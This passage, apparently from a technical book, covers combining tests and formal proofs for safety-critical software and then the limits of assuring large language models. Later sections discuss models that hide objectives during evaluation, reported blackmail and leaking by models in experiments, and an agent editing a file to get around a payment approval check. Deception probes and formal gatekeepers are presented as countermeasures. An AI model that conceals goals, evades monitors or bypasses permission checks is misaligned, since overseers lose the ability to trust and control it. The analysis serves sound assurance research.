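The Simulink study recommended running a checker first and testing whatever it leaves undecided. Dierkes's *Combining Test and Proof in MBAT* shows that a failed proof can also help choose those tests. Its example is an aircraft component that reads three sensors measuring the same quantity, bases its output on the middle value, and flags any sensor that disagrees too much with the others. The component keeps a running correction for each sensor. If rounding errors made these corrections grow, it might flag a healthy sensor or produce a number too large for the processor.

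A solver-based tool proved that, in exact arithmetic, no correction ever exceeds 1.0 if every sensor is accurate to within 0.5. A second tool, which analyses the C code with its rounding, could not confirm this. It did prove two weaker statements:

- No correction exceeds 1.0001 as long as the middle one of the three stays between −0.25 and 0.25.
- If no correction exceeds 0.96 in one cycle, none exceeds 1.0001 in the next.

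Together, these show that a violation can occur only if at least one correction passes 0.96 and the middle correction goes outside its limits. Testers can skip any case that doesn't meet both conditions.

The remaining cases are harder to reach because realistic input sequences rarely drive the component into an extreme state, while a solver can search for one directly, but only a few cycles ahead. Dierkes therefore uses both. An engineer describes the kind of use that should increase the corrections, a generator produces long sequences of such use, and bounded model checking then checks every possible input over the last few cycles. If it finds inputs that reach the target state, the result is an ordinary test that engineers can run on the real code.

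Solvers can generate tests for simpler programs too. A tool can collect the conditions along each path through the code and use a solver to find an input that meets them. For the original braking program, this would give one speed of 20 or less and one above 20. The solver provides only the inputs, so someone still has to know the right outputs. If the expected outputs come from the same formal model as the inputs, the tests won't catch a mistake in that model.

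Engineers can also prove some parts of a program and test others. A function contract states what a function requires of its inputs and what it guarantees about its output. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, point out that the same contract can serve as a formula for a prover and as a check that runs with the program. Suppose a prover can handle the braking code but not a library that the code calls. The prover can assume that the library satisfies its contract, and test runs can check the contract at every call. Together, the proof and the tests show that the braking code is correct whenever the library satisfies its contract, and that the library satisfied it in every tested call. If those calls resemble real use, the 3/n bound limits how often the library violates its contract.

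### When a valid proof supports a false claim

The alarm unit's logic is short, and a tool could prove that the relay operates whenever the reading exceeds a limit L. But the reading may be lower than the true temperature, so the proof doesn't guarantee an alarm whenever the plant is hotter than L, though a manager might read it that way. If tests and the monotonicity proof limit the conversion error to E, the relay operates whenever the true temperature exceeds L + E, provided the sensor's electronics add no error. For a sensor with a range of 500 degrees and an error of 1% of that range, an alarm set at 350 is guaranteed only when the true temperature is above 355. If the plant must not exceed 350 without an alarm, the limit has to be 345 or lower.

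A proof also covers only the cases that its assumptions allow. The monotonicity proof assumes that whoever configures the alarm unit sets the upper scaling limit above the lower one. If an installer swaps them, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to that unit. If two assumptions contradict each other, no case satisfies both, and a tool can prove anything from them. A quick way to detect this is to check whether any ordinary test cases meet the assumptions, because a proof that covers none of them is empty.

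Other assumptions concern the physical world. Every proof about the braking formula takes v to be the speed of the car, but a sensor that measures wheel rotation reads zero when the wheels lock and the car slides on ice. A test drive on a frozen track would reveal this problem, but more work on the formula would not. The developers can also keep checking an assumption after release, for example by having the car compare its wheel speed with its speed from satellite positioning and record any disagreement.

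A property can be correct but incomplete. For example, "The car brakes whenever the clear road is shorter than D" is true of a program that brakes all the time. To find such omissions, a team can damage the program on purpose and run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the property doesn't restrict what they changed. This check would have exposed the lack of a minimum distance in the braking property.

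Reviewers can look for missing requirements more systematically by checking whether every input condition has a specified output and every output has a specified condition. A tool can do part of this, such as checking whether the listed cases overlap or leave inputs uncovered. But Moy and Ledinot say that formal methods can't detect every missing requirement. They add that errors in systems already in service tend to be in the requirements rather than the code, which makes missing requirements the gap most worth an expert's time.

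Tests help here only if their expected answers come from a source other than the property. For the braking formula, that source could be measured stopping distances. For the alarm unit, Bishop and colleagues required a reference function independent of the code.

### One probability from both kinds of evidence

A clean run of tests suggests that a system rarely fails, while a proof suggests that it may have no faults, in which case it will never fail. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) combines these two kinds of evidence in a single calculation.

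Let p now stand for an assessor's confidence, before any tests, that the system has no faults. If it does have faults, let q be the probability that it fails on any one demand, meaning an occasion when it has to act. The system gets through k independent demands if it has no faults or if its faults stay hidden every time, so the probability of a clean run is p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ᵏ. Dividing the probability of k + m clean demands by the probability of k gives the chance of m more clean demands after k have passed:

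R(q) = [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ᵏ⁺ᵐ] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ᵏ].

Nobody knows q, so Strigini and Povyakalo use the value that makes R lowest. That value lies between the extremes. A large q lowers R only slightly because a system that fails often would almost certainly have failed during the k tests, and a tiny q also lowers it only slightly because failures would be so rare over the next m demands.

Take p = 0.9 and k = m = 1000, and write x for (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰. Then

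R = (0.9 + 0.1x²)/(0.9 + 0.1x),

which is lowest when x² + 18x − 9 = 0. This gives x = 0.487, so q is about 1 in 1,400, and R = 0.974. Before any tests, the assessor could guarantee only a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 demands. After 1,000 clean ones, the guaranteed chance of getting through another 1,000 is 97.4%.

If an assessor thinks many values of q are possible, R is still at least as high as it would be for the worst single value. Let A be the average of (1 − q)ᵏ over the possible values, weighted by how likely each one is. Some single value q₁ satisfies (1 − q₁)ᵏ = A, so replacing the spread with q₁ leaves the denominator of R unchanged. The replacement can't raise the numerator, because the average of (1 − q)ᵏ⁺ᵐ is never less than A raised to the power (k + m)/k.

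*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves a more general problem that includes this one as a special case. Its solution gives the lowest R as (1 − q)ᵐ(k + m)/k at the worst q. Here that is 0.487 × 2, which is again 0.974.

The result depends on p and the ratio of m to k, not on the sizes of m and k. The table gives the guaranteed chance that all future demands will be clean.

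| Confidence p in no faults | A tenth as many demands as tests | As many demands as tests | Ten times as many | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 97.4% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 99.6% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 99.96% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99% |

The first row has zeros even for a system with a long clean record because, when p is 0, R reduces to (1 − q)ᵐ, which approaches 0 as q approaches 1. An assessor who rules out a faultless system but assumes nothing else about q still allows for a system that nearly always fails and has been extraordinarily lucky so far. Any reasonable person would rule that out, but to do so they must add a belief about q and defend it.

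Such a belief can have a very large effect. Suppose the assessor decides that, if there are faults, every q from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Almost any faulty system would then have failed early in the tests. With p at 0.9, the chance of a failure in the second 1,000 demands therefore drops from 1 in 38 to about 1 in 18,000. The assumption has this effect even though it sounds neutral, or even pessimistic, since it makes the average faulty system fail half the time. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against it for that reason.

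### What the calculation can and cannot do

Confidence that a system has no faults is most useful when the system has a long working life. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, consider someone who wants to be 99% sure that a system will never fail in its lifetime. If the system will face 100 demands, its probability of failure on each demand can be at most about 1 in 10,000. The limit falls to 1 in a million for 10,000 demands, which is far harder to show by testing. Being 99% confident that the system has no faults is enough in both cases. That confidence also doesn't depend on how often each kind of demand occurs, so it carries over to a new operational profile with the same range of demands.

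The same idea partly rescues redundancy, which gave no trustworthy figure for ordinary programs because their failures tend to coincide. Suppose a reactor has two shutdown systems, either of which is enough. System A is complex and fails on 1 demand in 10,000. System B is simple and has a 1% chance of containing any fault. Even if a faulty B fails every time A does, both fail together on at most

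1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in a million demands.

Zhao and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Bev Littlewood and John Rushby. The two probabilities can be multiplied because B's 1% is the chance that the program has a fault at all, not the chance that it fails on a difficult demand. Both probabilities must still be known, and knowing that A is likely to fail on this particular demand must not change the chance that B has a fault.

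Clean tests do little to raise p itself. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that there are no faults, 9% sure that there are faults but q is below 1 in 1,000, and 1% sure that q is higher. An endless clean record would rule out only the last possibility. Zhao and colleagues show that, in the worst case, confidence that there are no faults rises only to 0.9/0.99, or 90.9%, because faultless software and software that almost never fails look the same in tests. The assessor therefore should not use the 97.4% from the earlier calculation as a new value of p.

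A single failure reduces both p and the guaranteed chance of future success to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this correct, since engineers normally withdraw a supposedly faultless system after a failure and find the cause. An assessor can keep the guaranteed chance above zero by also stating how likely q is to fall in each of several ranges, but the result then depends heavily on where the top range begins. In an example by Salako and Muhammad, a boundary at 1 in 100,000 lets the guaranteed chance recover towards 90.5% as failure-free demands accumulate after a failure, while a boundary at 1 in 1,000 keeps it from ever exceeding 0.0045%.

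All of this assumes that demands are independent. Salako and Muhammad note that even a small departure from independence can change such results significantly, which agrees with the earlier findings on tests that pass or fail together.

### Why p stays below 1, and who could justify it

Even when a tool has proved the property, p may be 0.9 instead of 1, because p concerns faults that could make the system unsafe in use, while the proof only compares the program with a written property. The property may be wrong, an assumption may be false, or the compiler or the prover may have a bug. Suppose the assessor is 97% sure of the property, 97% sure of the assumptions and 98% sure of the tools. If these doubts are independent, p is about 0.92. Testing an assumption or having an expert review the property can raise p, but repeating the proof with the same tool can't.

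A supplier may define a fault more narrowly, as any departure from the specification in its contract. The supplier's p could then be very high, but a customer who uses it in a safety calculation should also allow for mistakes in the specification.

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to support a value of p. One is to use a track record. If an organisation has used the same process on many similar products and none has shown a fault, the next one will probably have none either. The other is to estimate how many faults there were before verification and what share of them verification catches. If a program has five faults and verification has a 98% chance of catching each one, the chance that none is left is 0.98⁵, or about 90%.

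Both arguments need data that few organisations have. They also rely on past products, which may have faults that have not appeared yet, although the calculation can allow for this by giving a good product a tiny q instead of zero. The new product may also differ from the old ones in a relevant way. Developers with long internal records of similar systems are probably best placed to justify p, and a regulator would want to see those records. The libcrux dispute showed that the word "verified" on a package is not enough.

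A regulator can also run the calculation backwards to find how much confidence a claim requires, then ask what supports that confidence. For example, without further evidence about q, a developer needs a p of about 96% to claim a 99% chance that the system will get through as many further demands as it has already handled.

### What certification accepts

Regulators generally ask developers to meet a list of objectives rather than to give a value of p. Aviation rules specify in some detail where a proof can replace tests.

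Software for commercial aircraft has to satisfy a standard called DO-178C. Its supplement DO-333, RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), allows formal verification to replace some of the testing. Under the previous version of the standard, developers had to treat this as an alternative method and get the authorities to agree to it.

Airbus replaced unit tests with proofs for parts of the software on the A380, A350 and A400M. Unit tests normally check each small function against its detailed requirements. Airbus engineers instead wrote those requirements as logical formulas and used a tool to prove that the C code meets them. Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors include an Airbus engineer, report that this takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because the proofs are easy to repeat after a change.

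The proof replaced only those low-level tests. Airbus still tests the assembled software against its high-level requirements, which are written in ordinary language, and these tests also cover timing and hardware. Because the proofs are about source code, Airbus engineers also have to show that the compiler preserves the proved properties. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), an informational paper, explains that the objectives for the executable program are the same whether a developer uses tests or proofs. Using proofs adds an objective to the part of the standard on checking verification results.

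Proof can also replace structural coverage. A developer who uses proof has to do four other things instead:

- Show that every requirement has been proved, and justify every assumption.
- Show that the requirements are complete, so that each input condition has a specified output.
- Show that no output depends on an input that it shouldn't depend on.
- Look for code that no requirement calls for, by review or by analysis that isn't formal.

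The reason for the last of these is that no practical tool can find every piece of unneeded code, and the standard doesn't accept a tool that may miss some. A solver can still prove that a particular branch never runs.

At the business-jet maker Dassault-Aviation, proof mostly replaced human analysis. Its flight-control software relies on a few hundred conditions, most of which require a value to stay within a range. Engineers used to argue by hand that even abnormal inputs can't violate these conditions. Designing tests to violate them had been judged costly and inconclusive. Tools now prove about 85% of the conditions by calculating with ranges and the rest with theorem provers. Setting this up took one person about a month, and it saves about a month on every release.

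Even with DO-333 in place, NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* expected developers to need further guidance, and commissioned worked examples from Boeing and Rockwell Collins.

Neural networks are harder to fit into this system, because their behaviour comes from training data and is difficult to trace to written requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing separate guidance for them. It published Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI in March 2024, covering systems that assist people or act under human oversight (EASA, 2026). In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and in June 2026 it published a draft of Issue 3, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with nobody present. The draft was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) reports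 plans for a second formal proposal in 2026, which would apply the general specifications to each area of aviation.

This guidance sets objectives, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are no regulatory guidelines yet on which tools and methods to use to meet them. A developer can presumably offer a proof of robustness as evidence, but there is no counterpart to DO-333 that specifies which tests the proof would replace.

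At least one of EASA's objectives, "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", is specifically about tests. The ODD, or operational design domain, is the declared range of operating conditions, which is a parameter space. The guidance doesn't specify how to show that the coverage is complete. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the range into bins and requiring at least one test in every combination of bins.

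They try this on VerticalCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five inputs are the difference in height, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are closest and the previous advice. Dividing these into bins gives

100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations.

Giving the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice one bin each reduces the number of combinations to 192,000. Stefani and colleagues then use the physics of the encounter to remove combinations that they consider unable to lead to a collision. For example, an aircraft that climbs or descends at up to 3,200 feet per minute can change height by at most 533 feet in ten seconds. If a near-collision means passing within 100 feet vertically, and the other aircraft flies level, a height difference of more than 633 feet is safe with ten seconds to go. They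 also remove encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. This leaves 76,416 combinations, of which simulations already run for other purposes covered 2,001, or 2.6%.

In this proposal, a proof can replace the tests for any combination it shows to be harmless. Stefani and colleagues say that their reductions keep every combination that matters for safety, but this depends on generous assumptions. They assume that the other aircraft flies level, which it may not. They also count a bin as covered even if only one of the nine possible values of the previous advice has been tested, although that value can affect the system's next advice. The most doubtful step is removing combinations in which the aircraft are moving apart, because bad advice could bring them back together. In the ACAS Xu study, one collision happened after the networks turned an aircraft back into a path it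 had already cleared.

Stefani and colleagues also stress that covering a bin shows only that somebody tested it, and the system may still give bad advice elsewhere in the same bin. A proof could cover the rest of the bin, for example by using bound propagation to show that the network gives the same advice throughout. Developers could instead build the rounding that Bak and Tran used for ACAS Xu into the product, so that one run determines the advice for a whole bin. At 10,000 runs a second, working out the advice for all 55 million combinations would take about an hour and a half. The developers would still need a property to judge each piece of advice by, and a closed-loop check to show that following it keeps the aircraft apart.

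## How much of this works for large language models?

Working through every combination is practical for VerticalCAS because it has only five inputs. A large language model reads a sequence of tokens, and each extra token multiplies the number of possible sequences. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a computer can run a billion prompts a second, far more than any real one could. Running every three-token prompt would take about 12 days. Four-token prompts would take about 3,200 years, and five-token prompts about 320 million years.

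Most of these prompts are gibberish, but leaving out the gibberish doesn't help much. If only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. Leaving out the gibberish may also be unsafe, since the faulty tokens that embedding scans look for can make a model misbehave on prompts nobody would normally write.

Bound propagation avoids listing cases, but even the leading tool in the 2026 contest decided only 62% of the problems about vision transformers with around 70,000 weights. A language model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, is 100,000 times larger.

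### Properties with no formula

A verifier needs a precise statement to check, however fast it is. Some properties of language models can be stated precisely. For example, "the model never prints this password" means that, for every prompt x, the output M(x) doesn't contain a given string, and the only obstacle to proving it is size. "The model is not deceptive" has no such definition. Even if someone ran every four-token prompt through a tiny model, they would still have no formula for deciding which answers were deceptive.

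Dalrymple and colleagues explain why such formulas are hard to write with the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the formula would need a detailed model of the world. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* agreed that harm depends on context. For example, a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs care.

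A team can use a measurable stand-in for harm, such as a second network that scores each answer for harmfulness. "The score is always below 0.1" is a precise property, but proving it would not prove that the answers are harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in can track harm well in ordinary use and stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it.

### Two models with the same test record

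Without a formula, developers rely on tests in which people or other models judge the answers. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argued in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that governments expect too much of such tests. They compared 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks with the access that independent evaluators usually get. Some of the 21 call for evidence about properties such as hidden objectives, but evaluators mostly see only a model's outputs. The comparison relies partly on judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 against the original legal texts.

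Their central argument doesn't depend on the survey. A model that hides a property whenever someone evaluates it leaves the same record as a model that never had the property. Let h be the probability, before testing, that a model has a hidden objective and conceals it perfectly, and suppose that otherwise it has none. Both kinds of model pass every test, so after a clean record the probability of a hidden objective is

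(h × 1)/(h × 1 + (1 − h) × 1) = h.

If h was 5% before testing, it is still 5% after a million tests. A whole class of tests likewise failed to detect Li and Hai's doubled objective. The networks that Szász and colleagues altered gave wrong answers only in certain number formats, so a network can behave well in one setting and badly in another.

The argument is weaker if the concealment is imperfect. Suppose a model with a hidden objective reveals it in one test out of 1,000. It would then have only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests, and a clean record would reduce the probability of a hidden objective from 5% to about 0.26%. The value of a clean record therefore depends on how often such a model would reveal its objective, which testers can't reliably measure when they don't know the model's objectives. The rate could also fall as models get better at recognising tests.

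Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments by Aengus Lynch and colleagues in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked information when their goals conflicted with their instructions or their situation. The models could also distinguish tests from real use. These results make concealment more plausible, but because they came from behavioural tests, they also show that such tests can bring out bad behaviour in current models.

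Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence for many other claims. A single success is enough to show that a model has a capability, and a well-chosen sample can put limits on bias or on a specified kind of error. They regard Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework built around such claims, as the framework whose requirements best match what evaluators can check.

Defenders of behavioural evaluation go further, arguing that good tests within a structured safety argument can give useful probability bounds for AI, as they do for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers in those fields know much more about how their products fail, and that physics limits the conditions the products will meet. Another option is to design the deployment so that even a misaligned model can do only limited harm. Seth and Sankarapu say this answers a different question from the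 one in the laws. But it may be the more useful question for a developer deciding whether a deployment is safe, because answering it doesn't require proof that the model has no hidden objective.

### Examining a model's activations

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from a model's activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it processes a prompt. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum

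w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

of the activations a₁ to aₙ and flags the response if the result is above a threshold. Researchers choose the weights using responses that they already know to be honest or deceptive. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

Even at these error rates, the probes would raise many false alarms if deception were rare. If 100 responses in a million were deceptive, a probe would catch 95 to 99 of them and also flag about 10,000 honest responses. The error rates come from tests on known examples, so they may not hold for kinds of deception that the researchers didn't stage.

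Two other results support examining a model's internals. In a blind auditing game, teams with interpretability tools were much better at finding a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the data. Because the teams differed in access to data, the result doesn't show how much the tools contributed. Other researchers used probes on models that reason before answering and found that the internal signal for refusing a request can drop sharply just before the answer. An ordinary test would show any harmful answer that followed, but not the earlier intention to refuse.

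The proposal is for a voluntary pilot with three kinds of evidence:

- A linear probe must separate the relevant cases well enough that a random positive case outscores a random negative one at least 95% of the time.
- An activation-patching experiment must change the activations of chosen components and show that the behaviour changes substantially.
- A comparison must show that the relevant internal structure appeared during safety training.

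An independent verifier would repeat each experiment on secure hardware that keeps the weights secret, within a fixed computing limit such as one day on one high-end graphics processor. The verifier would publish the result even if it couldn't reproduce the experiments. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching experiments are practical now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but that the full set of experiments is not yet practical for models with more than 400 billion.

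The pilot wouldn't close the gap that motivates it. Evaluators can already judge its example claim, that a model refuses to help make biological weapons, from the model's outputs. The pilot excludes any claim that a verifier can't decide on a set of examples, such as "this model has no hidden objectives".

Seth and Sankarapu say that interpretability is not mature enough to settle such claims. Networks can represent more features than they have neurons, so a single neuron often takes part in several unrelated features. Sparse autoencoders, a popular method for separating these features, have done worse than simple probes on practical tasks. A probe can also give repeatable results without measuring what matters for safety, in which case the pilot could replace one weak form of assurance with another. Seth and Sankarapu hope that requiring three kinds of evidence to agree will prevent this.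 But all three kinds come from the same network and concern a property chosen by the same provider, so their errors could be correlated. If the pilot fails, Seth and Sankarapu think governments should ask for narrower claims.

### What researchers have proved about small transformers

Understanding how a network works internally can also help prove facts about its behaviour. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. The researchers proved lower limits on the share of the 64⁴ possible inputs (about 16.8 million) that a network gets right.

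The researchers first worked out how the networks do the task. Attention determines how much each number in the list influences the answer, and the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one. They then copy whatever they attend to, so the largest number usually dominates.

This understanding shortens the proof. The attention head's output is a weighted average, so a list that mixes several smaller numbers can't be harder for the network than the worst list that repeats just one of them. The proof can therefore check simpler lists, which keep the original list's largest and last numbers and fill the other places with those two and at most one other number from the original. If the network is right on all of these simpler lists, it is right on the original. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the list is. Running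 every input would multiply the work by 64 for each number added to the list.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the network separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared inputs | 2 million | 34.9% |
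| Use cruder approximations for two parts | 2 million | 28.3% |

The correction in the table deals with the dependency problem that also affects interval arithmetic. Suppose one part of a network contributes y and another contributes −y plus a small term, where y ranges from 0 to 10. Bounding the parts separately gives a lower bound of about −10 for their sum. Gross and colleagues move the average effect of y from the second part into the first, where it cancels, and then bound only what remains.

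The shortest proofs are too loose to be useful as safety claims, because the accuracy they guarantee is 70% or less for networks that are right 99.9% of the time. Networks this small don't need short proofs either, since a modern graphics processor can do 140 trillion operations in seconds. The experiment is useful as a trial of a method for networks too big to run on every input, but it revealed a serious obstacle to using the method on them. When Gross and colleagues replaced several of a network's matrices with simple approximations, each approximation had a small error. A proof has to assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way, so the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proved accuracy was trivial. The errors didn't build up like this in the real network, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation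 of why.

Researchers can also use the method to compare explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to turn a proposed explanation of a network into a proof and check how short the proof is and how tight a bound it gives. Among the 151 networks, those that fitted the simple explanation more closely tended to get tighter bounds.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a different kind of property. A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe produces some behaviour. They usually check it by fixing the rest of the network at constant values and comparing outputs on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues require the outputs to stay close throughout a region Z around those inputs:

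for every z in Z, ‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ.

The method joins the network to a copy of the circuit that reads the same input, then uses α,β-CROWN, the contest winner, to check the combined network. A second version of the property also lets the fixed values vary. In the experiments, circuits chosen by sampling stopped matching the network after extremely small changes to the input. All the experiments used image networks of the kind verification researchers normally study, so the guarantees don't yet cover a language model.

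Hadad and colleagues also show that a circuit may not be the smallest possible even if no single component can be removed from it. In one of their examples, a network combines yes-or-no signals with the "exclusive or" operation, in which two equal signals cancel. One component carries x₂ and two others carry x₁, so the three together give x₂. Removing any one of them changes the answer, but the first component alone also gives x₂. A researcher who stopped at the set of three would wrongly conclude that x₁ matters. Finding a circuit from which no single component can be removed can take a number of verifier runs proportional to the square of the number of components, or around a million for 1,000 components.

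A proof about a circuit shows that part of a network behaves like the whole. Proving that this behaviour is safe requires specifying a separate safety property.

### Proofs about the software around a model

Proofs are much more practical for the ordinary software between a language model and the things it can affect. Suppose an assistant can make payments, and a permission check has to stop any payment that the user hasn't approved. The property to prove is that the software sends an amount to a recipient only if the user has approved that amount for that recipient and the approval hasn't already been used. This must hold whatever text the model produces and in whatever order events happen.

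The proof can treat the model's output as unknown, as bounded model checking does with sensor readings. It then holds for a model of any size, including one that acts to evade the check. Suppose the software checks the approval and then reads the amount again from a file that the model can edit. Tests would pass with a model that leaves the file alone, but a solver could find the sequence in which the user approves £10, the software checks the approval, the model changes the amount in the file to £1,000 and the software pays it.

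Engineers have already verified software of this kind. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* cites seL4, an operating-system core with a full formal proof, and a US defence research programme that used formal methods to remove exploitable bugs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest further targets, including computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI chips that work only in permitted places.

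The proof of the permission check covers payments only if the assistant has no other way to make them, and the libcrux faults show how easily unverified code can undermine a verified part. The check also can't detect whether the assistant misled the user into approving a payment.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach from software permissions to effects in the world. Their 2024 proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

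The verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it, so nobody has to prove that the network behaves correctly on every prompt. For example, an AI system might propose a schedule for an electricity grid. The world model would give the possible range of demand, and the specification would say that no line may carry more than its rated load. The verifier would reject any schedule it couldn't prove safe. The network's size is then no longer an obstacle, but somebody still has to supply the specification and a good enough description of the grid.

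Dalrymple and colleagues include a simple calculation of what an imperfect description costs. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 10,000, this gives 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. Guarantees over many steps therefore need either a very accurate model or regular checks of the model against reality.

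Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that such models won't be available for the most serious threats. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in its landing software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. Removing that share would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

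Dickson's main example is a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect simulator, scientists would need detailed measurements of a body to start from. Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a DNA machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden changes to its circuits.

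*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the proposal, argues that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. A model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature. For a virus, scientists could check whether any of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, which requires modelling a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a body. The co-author accepts that this check would reject some useful gene therapies. Cryptographic methods and tamper-resistant hardware could tie a proof to a particular machine.

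The cautious approach makes the biological problem smaller, but the co-author acknowledges that the problem is still beyond current methods. The approach also leaves out some threats. Dickson had pointed out that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, and a check on whether a virus can enter cells would miss that.

The co-author has a better answer to doubts about long guarantees, which is to let a system switch between an advanced controller and a simple, trusted one. The verifier then has to show only that the trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety after the advanced controller's next few steps. It doesn't have to predict everything the advanced controller might do later. This approach resembles the braking rule that Prebet and colleagues used for cars.

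Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects more generally that a world model and a specification only move the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people worked directly on what could go wrong. The co-author replies that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit. Moving the problem is useful for an electricity grid, because engineers already have good models of grids and can test them. The two sides largely agree that it achieves little for a chatbot. Dickson doesn't expect chatbots with proofs that they will never misinform anyone, and the co-author concedes that natural language is too open for a formal specification of safety to look feasible.

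### What changes when AI systems write the proofs

When Dickson was writing in 2024, proofs about software took a lot of expert labour. AI systems can now write long proofs, and nobody has to trust the system that wrote one because a small program checks each step and rejects any that is invalid. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but checking it takes comparatively little computation.

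The Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) called off its selection of a team to develop specialised AI for this work. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so quickly that many of the abilities the programme needed seemed likely to arrive anyway. The programme moved the money into tools for writing and checking formal models. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple favoured a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

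Automating proofs should help most with the software around a model, where the properties are fairly easy to write and much of the effort is human labour. Bishop and colleagues needed 15 days to prove that one alarm unit's reading never reverses, and an AI system might now do most of that work. Automation should help less with proofs about large networks. If Gross and colleagues are right that there is often no short reason why small errors don't build up, then there is often no short proof for a better prover to find.

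AI-written proofs also make the choice of property more important. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis from May 2026, says that as proving scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and check carefully. An AI system rewarded for proofs can't pass by handling only the test cases, but it could still exploit a weak specification. If it also writes the specification, it could choose one that is easy to satisfy. Many programs may satisfy even a good specification, and an AI system could hide something harmful in its choice among them. The co-author's reply to critics suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is unique. The system could then only give that answer or decline, which limits it to one bit of information.

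Dickson expected AI to help with proving but doubted that it would help enough with modelling before superintelligence, by which point it would be too late. Progress in proving therefore doesn't settle the disagreement. AI systems can draft formal models and look for cases that a specification gets wrong, and the co-author expects this to speed up modelling considerably. But people still need measurements and experiments, as well as proofs, to make sure the draft matches the world.

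The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme is concentrating on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.
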